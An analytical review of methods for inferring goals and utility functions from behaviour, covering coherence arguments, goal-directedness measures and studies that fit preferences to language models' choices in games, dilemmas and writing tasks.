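*Coherence arguments* are often the reason for expecting a capable agent to maximise utility. They hold that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some people have concluded that advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objects that this doesn't follow, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. To construct one, we let utility depend on the whole history of what the agent saw and did:

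U(history) = 1 if every action in it is one that the agent would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

A cleaner that spins on the spot all night maximises this function perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation of Nadia's cake-eating is constructed in the same way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, including behaviour nobody would call goal-directed.

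The claim has content again if we limit what the utility function may depend on. Suppose a man with a cup of tea pays a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for juice, and a third to swap the juice for tea. If his utility u depends only on his drink and how much he has spent, the three swaps imply

u(tea, 3p spent) > u(juice, 2p spent) > u(coffee, 1p spent) > u(tea, nothing spent).

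So he would rather have tea and be three pence poorer than have the same tea and keep his money. No utility function that always increases with money allows this. Likewise, the test of Clara's giving could rule out some patterns of giving because Afriat's theorem concerned a utility that depended only on the two payoffs and increased with both.

But the restriction is an assumption about the agent and may be false. If the man enjoys haggling, a function that ignores the swaps themselves leaves out what he wants. A restriction can also fail because the agent has no complete ranking of its options. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that someone forced to choose between options they can't compare may choose at random and later reverse the choice. An observer who assumes a complete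 ranking will mistake this for limited rationality.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about what the coherence arguments show. An agent could be under pressure to become goal-directed even though coherence permits any behaviour. Training could provide this pressure, since rewarding a system for its later results will tend to remove habits like paying for circular swaps. That is a good reason to expect the system's utility to depend on outcomes, but it relies on knowing how the system was trained, which is not part of the coherence arguments.

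### Agents and devices

We can also test whether a description in terms of goals predicts behaviour better than a description without them. Orseau and colleagues compare two kinds of explanation. An *agent* pursues some goal u, and a *device* follows some rule d that turns inputs directly into outputs. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand,

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

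where M_agent = Σ P(u) × P(behaviour | u) and M_device = Σ P(d) × P(behaviour | d). The sums run over all the goals and all the rules that the observer considers.

Orseau and colleagues applied this to an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons. It takes one of the best moves towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and every value of ε is equally likely beforehand. A device chooses its move using only its previous move and what is in the square ahead.

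Suppose the object moves ten squares to the right across an empty floor, with the magenta balloon straight ahead and the other three directly behind. For an agent that wants the magenta balloon, the probability of ten correct moves is (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε. Since this is one of four goals, M_agent is about 1/44, or 0.023. The device receives the same inputs every time, so its rule must produce the same one of four moves ten times. The probability of this, averaged over all its possible rules, is 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or 0.0035. The object is therefore an agent with probability 87%. If the magenta balloon were also behind it, the same ten moves would favour the device by about 2,300 to 1.

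The table shows Orseau and colleagues' own results. The numbers are negative logarithms of M_device and M_agent, so the lower one wins.

| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |
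| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 with a fixed goal, 30.3 if the goal can change | Depends on the agent model |

The last row shows how an observer can misjudge an imperfect agent. An observer who assumed a fixed goal would conclude that the object had no goal, even though its path makes sense for an agent that changed its goal.

The method's answer depends on the goals and rules the observer lists. An object that followed the walls counted as a device, although it could be described as wanting to avoid walls, which wasn't one of the four goals. The lists can't include everything, because if devices can be any computer program, one of them contains a planner and a goal. The device description of any agent is then longer than its agent description only by the length of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity argument relies on the same kind of bound. Orseau and colleagues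 suggest penalising slow programs as well as long ones, which would count against device programs that contain planners.

Even confidently classifying a system as an agent doesn't show that anything inside it is pursuing the goal. Orseau and colleagues describe a Go program as wanting to win, but that program is AlphaGo's policy network, which plays well just by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead.

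### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better a utility function predicts an agent's actions than random guessing does:

MEG_U(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)].

MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The sum runs over the agent's decisions, n is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the agent does under its policy π. The model π_β is the maximum causal entropy policy for U. Since the formula uses whichever β predicts best, the agent doesn't have to be competent to get a positive score, and rescaling U doesn't change the score.

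In their example, a mouse is in a corridor, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives this a probability of 80%, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's action is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score for wanting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a single decision between two actions.

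A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that an agent is unlikely to do that badly by accident, and mention that one could give such agents a negative score instead. So the score alone can't rule out the sign reversal that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

The score also depends on what U can depend on. Suppose a mouse always goes left. If U depends only on whether the mouse gets cheese, the score is 0, because the mouse gets cheese half the time, as it would by moving at random. If U depends on where the mouse ends up, the score is 0.69. If U can depend on the mouse's actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards things other than actions, such as the states of the environment. They say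 that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would reveal little, for the same reason.

When the observer doesn't know U, the program searches for the utility function with the highest score. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' tests, simulated agents in a 4 × 10 grid had to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. The researchers made the task easier by widening the region from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward function fell, because more policies now did well at it. The score for the best-fitting function stayed high, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want only those. The function that best explained the behaviour was therefore narrower than the goal the agents were optimising. An observer could detect the difference by blocking the nearest squares, because the agents would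 then go to the others, which have no value under the narrower function.

The score can't reliably distinguish means from ends. Suppose Ivan saves money only because he wants to buy a house, and his decisions affect whether he gets one only by changing how much he has saved. MacDermott and colleagues prove that such an agent scores at least as high for the intermediate goal (savings) as for the final one (the house). They consider this an advantage, because an observer can find evidence of a goal before Ivan buys the house. But an observer who took savings to be Ivan's final goal would wrongly expect him to keep his money when a suitable house came up for sale.

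The scores describe behaviour only in the situations the agent encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first action can get very different scores if that action leads to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment could help separate real goals from ones that correlate with them, but leave this to later work.

### Predicting without goals

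If we attribute goals to agents in order to predict their behaviour, a description without goals might sometimes predict it better. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes people as following routines, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. An observer can predict this behaviour without knowing where the pedestrian is going.

Their method, ROTE, asks a language model to write up to 30 short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour so far. It then weights the programs by

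P(program | history) ∝ P(program) × Π P(action | observation, program).

Each program outputs one action at every step. That action gets a probability of 1 − ε and the other actions share the rest, so a few wrong predictions don't rule a program out. A program's prior is the probability the language model gave its text, which tends to be lower for longer programs. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the programs and takes a weighted vote.

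Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with asking a language model directly for the next action and with a method that infers beliefs and goals. The table gives each method's accuracy with its best language model.

| Whose behaviour | ROTE | Asking directly | Inferring goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in a grid, several moves ahead | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in the same grid, several moves ahead | 33% | 18% | 16% |
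| Simulated household agents, next tool used | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE clearly predicted best, but the comparison is weak evidence against goal inference. Random guessing would be right about 17% of the time in the grid, which had six possible actions, and about 5% in the household, which had 19 tools. The goal-inference method did no better than this for people or for household agents, and with two of the three language models it scored zero on all three tests. This suggests that the implementation was failing, so we can't infer much from these results about how well a working one would predict.

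The grid tasks also suited ROTE. Jha and colleagues wrote ten routines, seven of them patrols, for the scripted agents, and then asked ten people to act them out. The test therefore shows that programs can predict people who have been told to follow a routine. On average, ROTE predicted these people's next moves about as well as human onlookers did. It did better on repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. The onlookers did much better on some others, including moving all the pink blocks to a corner, where knowing the goal helps.

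After watching a scripted agent for 20 steps, ROTE also predicted the same agent's actions in a different grid more accurately than the other methods did, without changing its programs or their weights. So predicting well in new situations isn't enough to show that an agent has a goal, since a description that mentions no goal can do it too. A program can also include a goal, for example by finding the shortest path to a green block. But Jha and colleagues tested only predictions of actions, not whether such a program identifies what a person wants.

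### Predicting an agent in a changed environment

Bellot and colleagues ask how much an observer can predict about an AI system even when the utility description is literally true. They assume that the system has a *world model*, which represents what causes what, and takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees these effects, including the utility Y, which lies between 0 and 1. The observer therefore knows the system's goal, but not what its world model predicts outside training.

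In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Y is 1 if the patient recovers. There are five equally common types of patient, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart:

| Type | Blood pressure at the target level | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
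| 5 | No | No | No |

In training, B cures 60% of patients and A cures 40%, so the AI prescribes B. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the target level. Types 1 and 4 were already at that level, so the second drug changes nothing for them. But the training data don't show how the other three types respond once their blood pressure changes.

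The AI's world model must include some cure rate for each treatment among the new patients, but the observer doesn't know those rates. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything in the training data. In one, treatment A would cure 20% of the new patients and treatment B 80%, so the AI would still prescribe B. In the other, A would cure 80% and B 40%, so the AI would switch to A.

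We can calculate how strongly the AI might prefer either treatment. Among all patients, 40% are of types 1 and 4 and recover with B, and 20% are of type 4 and recover with A. The other 60% might all recover or all fail to recover with either treatment. If they recover only with A, the expected utility of B is 0.4 and that of A is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the AI prefers A by 0.4. If they recover only with B, the expected utility of A is 0.2 and that of B is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so the AI prefers B by 0.8. The observer therefore can't rule out a preference for either treatment.

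Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation. Let z be the condition that the change imposes and c whatever else the AI knows about the case. For each decision d, let q_d be the probability of z in training, p_d the probability of c and z together, and m_d the average utility when both hold. The observer can rule out a decision d\* exactly when there is another decision d for which

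m_d p_d / (p_d + 1 − q_d) > (m_d\* p_d\* + 1 − q_d\*) / (p_d\* + 1 − q_d\*).

The left side is the lowest expected utility the AI could assign to d, and the right side is the highest it could assign to d\*. If the AI knows nothing else about the patient, p equals q and both denominators are 1.

The result depends strongly on how common the new condition was in training. Suppose 90% of the original patients had been at the target level, and B had cured all of them and A half. B would then be worth at least 0.9 after the change, and A at most 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the observer could rule out A. Observing an AI grounded in several environments also narrows the possibilities. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer can never rule out any decision, whatever the training data.

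### What the system believes about fairness and harm

An observer might also want to know whether the AI believes its decisions are unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define perceived unfairness as the difference in utility that the AI would expect if the same person had belonged to another group, for example another gender. If the average utility for people in the original group is m, this difference can be anything from −m to 1 − m. This range always includes zero, so the observer can never conclude that the AI believes it is being unfair. The range is also always 1 wide, so the observer can't conclude that the AI believes it is close to fair.

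Beliefs about harm are easier to limit. Harm is the utility that a person loses compared with a default decision. In the medical example, if B is the default, A harms the patients who would have recovered with B but don't recover with A. These patients make up at least 20% of the total, because B cures 60% and A cures 40%, and at most 60%, because only 60% recover with B. A grounded AI must therefore believe that prescribing A instead of B would harm between 20% and 60% of patients. (These figures follow from the paper's definition of harm. The paper's formula doesn't match that definition, since it would give a harm of 1 when both treatments cure everyone.) The paper's introduction says that an observer can't infer harm or fairness from behaviour. That is true of the exact amount of harm, but the limits can still be informative.

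### Relaxing the assumptions

Bellot and colleagues relax several of their assumptions, and calculate what this does to the medical example:

| Assumption | Lowest value of B minus A | Lowest value of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The world model is only roughly accurate in training | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI maximises its own measure of health, which is good at least 90% of the time when Y is | −0.64 | −0.82 |

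If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's own measure relates to Y, both values fall to −1 and the observer can learn nothing about the AI's preference from its behaviour. Causal knowledge instead narrows the range.

The paper also considers a "bounded" AI, which maximises utility only approximately. It reliably rejects a decision only if another is better by more than some threshold λ. In the version where 90% of patients were at the target level, B was better than A by at least 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35. The observer can still rule out A if λ is 0.2, but not if λ is 0.4.

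This covers an agent that can't tell similar options apart, but limited planning and memory can cause much larger losses. An agent that stops searching early may never consider the best plan. The observer could set λ to the most utility the agent might lose through poor planning, but this loss may be larger in an unfamiliar environment than it was in training. If the loss could be as high as 1, the observer can't rule anything out.

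An observer who knows how the agent's planning is limited can do better. Suppose the AI compares treatments only by their effects in the first week. The observer can apply the same theorem to first-week recovery, provided the training data include it. This may predict the AI's choices well, even though the hospital and the AI's designers care about more than first-week recovery. If the observer doesn't know how far ahead the AI looks, they can rule out a treatment only if it fails the test for every plausible horizon.

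Forgetting can make an agent easier to predict. If the medical AI forgets that a patient is taking the second drug, it will treat the patient like those in training and prescribe B. An observer who knows that the AI always forgets can therefore rule out A, which the observer couldn't do if the AI had a perfect memory. But if the AI only sometimes forgets, it may prescribe A when it remembers the drug.

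## What choices reveal about the goals of language models

The observer of the medical AI knew what the AI was maximising, but an observer of a language model first has to find out whether any utility function describes the model's choices, and then whether that function is related to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

In some ways language models are easier to study than people. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times in separate conversations, so earlier trials can't affect later ones. But the model's answers may depend on details that have nothing to do with any goal, such as which option comes first.

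### Whether one utility function fits the choices

Mazeika and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the choices. Their method assumes that each outcome's utility varies a little at random around an average, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The choices formed coherent rankings of the outcomes. Some rankings included preferences that the developers had not intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

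Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were either policies or saving a certain number of people from a given country, people of a given religion, or animals of a given species. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and outcome type. Some of those predictions were probably easy, because three of the four outcome types include a number of lives, and it would not be surprising if a model preferred saving 1,000 people to saving ten.

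A ranking can predict most winners correctly and still be wrong about how often each one wins. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked at those frequencies. They gave seven models every pairing of 50 items in four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities is larger, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. If a single ranking lies behind the choices, and noise affects every item equally, then

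P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C), whenever both of these are at least 1/2.

If a model chooses according to a single ranking with equal noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it has to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that nearly every model violated this rule on nearly every task, by more than such a ranking could plausibly produce. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations remained when the researchers kept the wording of the question and the order of the options fixed.

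The test assumes equal noise, so a model with only one ranking can fail it if some of its estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a model estimates the population of city A at 700,000 and city B at 600,000, both with near certainty, while its estimate for city C varies around 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500,000. It will pick A over B almost every time, B over C 58% of the time and A over C 66% of the time. To pass the test, it would have to pick A over C almost every time too. Uneven noise that is normally distributed can't explain the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because it never makes a model's usual choices form a cycle. It could explain some of the other violations.

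Chawla and colleagues favour a different explanation, which comes from the theory of voting. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings at random: A, B, C; or B, C, A; or C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but overall the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Their statistical model lets every answer come from one of up to five rankings and allows for guessing:

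P(i over j) = Σ π_k × [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × exp(u_ik)/(exp(u_ik) + exp(u_jk))], with the sum running over the rankings k.

Here π_k is the probability of using ranking k, α_k is the probability of guessing, and u_ik is the utility of item i in that ranking.

A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas. The model protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. Human answers to the same dilemmas split into several rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma's, and another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women.

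Several rankings can be a sign of confusion rather than of separate sets of values. Four of the seven models also needed several rankings to compare the populations of cities, where values play no part. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The city answers can be checked against census figures, but the moral dilemmas have no equivalent record.

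The mixture improved most on a single ranking at predicting held-out choices for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. For jokes and cities the gain was small or absent, although the fit had found more than one ranking for most models. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise correlated between comparisons could produce similar patterns, and that nobody has independently confirmed the rankings they inferred. They make a strong case against one ranking with equal noise, but a weaker one for several distinct value systems. If there are several, an average utility function may not describe any of them.

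### Portfolios and prices

Choices can also depend on things that no sensible utility function would include, such as an option's position. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) offered twelve models pairs of financial portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and required a one-letter answer. The models consistently preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower standard deviation, and few of their choices formed cycles. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on a measure where 1 means treating identical portfolios alike.

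Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse also changed the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A Boltzmann-rational agent's odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the values of those two options. So these choices contradict the agent model that much of inverse reinforcement learning relies on, at least when the number of options varies.

Buchanan and Foster corrected for position by showing each pair in both orders. They then fitted the utility function

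value = expected return − r × (variance + expected return²),

where r measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with r between about 0.003 and 0.011. The difference is large enough to matter. Suppose one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. An agent prefers the safer one if r is above 0.0056. By these estimates, Qwen 3 (8B) would usually take the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 (8B) the safer one.

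For seven of the models, the researchers could read scores called *logits* instead of sampling answers. A language model calculates a logit for every word or part of a word that could come next, and at the standard setting it picks each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Buchanan and Foster treat the logits as utilities that they can observe directly instead of inferring, which overstates what the logits add. The difference between the logits for "A" and "B" is the logarithm of the odds of answering "A" instead of "B", so reading it is equivalent to asking the same question an unlimited number of times. That removes sampling error, but the observer still has only the model's policy, which doesn't separate goals from mistakes.

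Some systems use language models to estimate what a person wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of someone's preferences and asked about prices in two ways. Suppose a model says that this person would pay at most $400 for a flight that costs $300, and at most $500 for another that costs $350. The first flight leaves the person $100 better off and the second $150, so the person would be indifferent between them if the second cost $50 more. Ford and colleagues also asked the models for this price change directly, and checked whether the two answers agreed.

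The two methods gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%. Even the best-fitting utilities left an average error of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so weak or outdated systems don't fully explain these results.

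This test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whatever they buy. It also includes no human answers, and people are inconsistent about prices too. The result is still a problem for a system that acts on a user's inferred utility, because its recommendation can depend on which question the developer chose to ask.

### Whether the fitted utility influences behaviour

A model that reliably picks one outcome over another may still do nothing to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with writing competitions. They asked their seven models for essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three language models then judged which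 text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the texts written for high-ranked outcomes should have won more often. Zhou and Ackerman ran 8,400 of these comparisons. They also tested whether other changes to the instructions affected quality:

| Comparison | Wins for the first version, excluding ties | Combinations of model and task with a clear effect |
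|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea to make an effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the promised outcomes had at most a small effect on average. The second row shows that the models could write better and that the judges could notice the improvement.

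Several simpler explanations also fail. The models weren't already doing their best in both versions, because texts written with the plea for effort easily beat those written with the ordinary prompt from the effort test, while texts for high-ranked outcomes didn't. The outcomes weren't too similar in value either, since a larger difference in fitted utility didn't lead to more wins, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives had no visible effect. Letting the models reason before writing their essays also made no difference.

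A harder question is whether the models expected their writing to have consequences. As with other choices under uncertainty, their behaviour reveals only the product of how much they value an outcome and how much they expect their effort to change its probability. A model could value saving 1,000 lives very highly but think the sponsor very unlikely to keep its promise, and so write the same essay with or without that promise.

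Zhou and Ackerman partly answer this. When they promised funding for something harmful, the texts the models wrote won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no promised outcome, so the models did not ignore the promise altogether. However, developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, and that training could make a model write less well whenever a prompt mentions something harmful, even if it makes no forecast of what the sponsor will do.

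Zhou and Ackerman conclude that seemingly misaligned preferences in these choices are not necessarily a safety concern. The evidence supports this conclusion for the effort a model puts into a writing task, but it is less clear for tasks where the output is itself a choice between outcomes. They cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model that allocates money could follow its ranking of outcomes even if the ranking never makes it try harder. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most capable models because of the cost.

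### Separating what a model values from how it decides

All of these fits treat departures from the best choice as noise. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, instead infer a model's preferences together with several specific kinds of mistake. They call the combination the Preference-Behavior Model. Its utility function depends on the money a language model earns in a game, the money its partner earns, and a score for the environment:

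U = [m × ((1 − h) × own + h × partner's) − q × |own − partner's| + v × environment] / 10.

The weight m is for money, and h is the share of m placed on the partner's money, so h = 0 is pure selfishness and h = 1 is pure altruism. The weight q measures dislike of inequality and is negative for an agent that likes inequality. The weight v is for the environment. Choices alone can't separate the scale of the weights from the rationality parameter, so Abels and colleagues fix the scale by requiring m, |q| and v to add up to 1. They also rule out negative values of m and v, a normative assumption that excludes an agent that wants to lose money or damage the environment.

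In each round the language model picks a whole number x from 0 to 10. Its choice can depart from the best one in five ways:

- The rationality parameter β allows for ordinary noise.
- A discount factor δ reduces the weight of later rounds.
- With probability ω, the agent considers only the current round.
- A bias b makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action, or less likely if b is negative.
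- With probability ε, the agent picks at random.

Together these give

P(x) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(x) + ω × P_one(x)] + ε/11.

P_full is the probability that the agent chooses action x when it considers all the remaining rounds, and P_one is the probability when it considers only the current round. Each is proportional to exp(β × value of x), multiplied by exp(b) if x repeats the last action. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the agent's preferences and mistakes together, starting from a prior that favours agents who plan well.

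Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B each played three games with a scripted partner. In the *public goods game*, a contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together. In the *collective-risk game*, both players may lose part of what they kept if their combined contributions fall below a threshold. In the *common-pool game*, the players draw on a shared stock that regrows but can collapse. The players' actions also change the environmental score, which doesn't count toward either player's payoff.

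Abels and colleagues told the language models exactly how their partner would behave, so mistaken beliefs about the partner should play little part in the models' choices. They varied the stakes and the number of rounds across 500 scenarios per game, and ran 100 of these ten times each to measure noise. The last round is especially useful because the agent has nothing left to plan for, so its choice depends on what it values. Earlier choices also depend on how far ahead it looks.

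### Generous answers and selfish play

Abels and colleagues also gave the models fifteen tests that economists and psychologists use to measure people's preferences, such as dividing money with someone else. Without any instructions about what to value, all three models gave the other person's payoff about half of the total weight they placed on money. In the games, that share was close to zero. The models also gave the environment less weight in the games, in some cases close to none.

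These estimates imply very different behaviour. Suppose each token an agent contributes returns 0.4 tokens to the agent and 0.8 to its partner, and the agent cares only about how much money each of them gets. The agent loses 0.6 tokens for each one it contributes, so contributing is worthwhile if 0.8h is more than 0.6(1 − h), or when h is above 0.43. An agent with h = 0.5 should contribute everything, and one with h = 0 should contribute nothing.

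The researchers checked this in the last round, where poor planning can't be the explanation. In every game, every model's choices earned it more money than the tests had predicted. The difference was largest for Muse Glimmer and Qwen in the public goods game, where the tests predicted a fairly even division but the models kept most of the money.

Neither result has to be a mistake. A language model may take a question about sharing as a request to be fair, and the rules of a game as a request to win. A utility function that depends only on payoffs cannot account for this, just as it could not account for the people who gave less when nobody could find out. Abels and colleagues suggest further experiments that vary the number of competing objectives separately from how the outcomes are presented.

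Selfish play can also look considerate. In the collective-risk game, contributing enough to prevent a loss protects both players, and in the common-pool game, taking too much reduces the taker's own returns. An observer who saw only these two games and didn't account for the incentives could easily overestimate how much the models cared about their partners.

### Goals assigned by instruction

With a language model, a researcher can also assign a goal and check whether the method recovers it. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment and one that weighs its own money and its partner's equally. The personas described these priorities in words and left the model to choose its actions. For the 23 personas with defined weights, the correlation between intended and inferred weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game,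 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the preference tests.

Many of the personas have extreme weights, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The averages show that the method separates the extremes much better than the values in between:

| Intended weight | Inferred from games | Inferred from preference tests |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism (h) of 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism (h) of 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
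| Money (m) of 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (m) of 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (m) of 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Inequality (q) of −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |

The persona that cares only about the environment produced the strangest result. Its inferred environmental weight was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game, but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully in the common-pool game. The game may also be a poor test, since sparing the stock often benefits the player as well as the environment. If the choices carried no information, the estimate would stay at the middle of the prior, about 0.3.

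When an inferred weight differs from the intended one, the cause could be the language model or the inference method. To find out which, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in scenarios they had left out of the fit. Their full model, which fitted both the weights and five kinds of mistake, predicted these choices better than a version that kept the intended weights and fitted only the mistakes, so at least some of the departures from the instructions were systematic. It also did better than a version that fitted the weights but assumed almost perfect planning and choice.

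That last comparison is less demanding than it sounds, because a model that expects almost no errors does very badly whenever an agent makes one. A Boltzmann-rational model with fitted weights would avoid this problem by fitting β alone, but none of the four main comparisons includes such a model. They show that allowing for mistakes helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from modelling short-sightedness and repetition instead of ordinary noise.

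Abels and colleagues also used the weights and mistakes inferred in one game, unchanged, to predict choices in the other two. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of an observer who knew the intended weights and assumed optimal play. Parameters from the collective-risk game transferred best, perhaps because it shares features with both of the others. Parameters from the common-pool game predicted the outcomes of the public goods game worse than the intended weights did.

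This is better evidence than a good fit within one game, because a description that only summarised the choices in one game would be of little use for predicting choices in the next. But it still fits more than one account of what the models value. Abels and colleagues point out that a low contribution could reflect little concern for others, short-sighted planning or heavy discounting, and that fitting all of these together does not establish a unique way to separate preferences from mistakes. The researchers also tried only one wording of each game and persona, and all the games had the same three kinds of outcome. If the partner's behaviour were unknown, the models' wrong expectations about it could be mistaken for preferences.

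### Looking for the effects of training

Developers shape a language model's behaviour by training it towards an objective, so an observer might hope to recover that objective from the model's choices. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, followed inferred preferences through training with the help of a model of politeness in people. In their task, someone has baked a cake and asks how it was. The language model learns how many stars out of five the cake deserves and chooses among eight phrases. The utility of a phrase is

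w_inf × ln P(true rating | phrase) + w_soc × (the rating the listener will infer, on average) + w_pre × ln P(intended impression | phrase).

The first term rewards honesty, the second rewards kindness, and the third rewards giving the intended impression of how the speaker balances the two. The modeled speaker then makes a Boltzmann choice.

Suppose the cake deserves one star. A listener who hears "terrible" thinks one star is 80% likely and expects 1.2 stars. A listener who hears "not amazing" thinks one star is 30% likely and expects 2 stars. "Terrible" therefore scores higher on honesty by ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98, and "not amazing" scores higher on kindness by 0.8. If we leave out the third term, a speaker with weights of 0.6 on honesty and 0.4 on kindness prefers "terrible", because its weighted advantage in honesty (0.59) is larger than the weighted advantage of "not amazing" in kindness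 (0.32). A speaker with the weights reversed prefers "not amazing" (0.48 against 0.39).

When Murthy and colleagues instructed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or to be kind, the inferred weights shifted as expected, and by more than they do in people. The fitted weights predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Beating random weights is a weak test, but it does show that the fitted weights contain some information.

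They then trained two smaller models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, in eight different ways, varying the starting model, the training algorithm and the set of human or synthetic feedback. One set rewarded truthfulness and following instructions, while the other emphasized avoiding harm more, so the researchers expected the first to produce a higher weight on honesty. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The starting model, with the text it had originally learned from, seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback or the algorithm did. An observer who took these weights as the objective of the latest round of training would therefore have been partly measuring the effects of earlier training.

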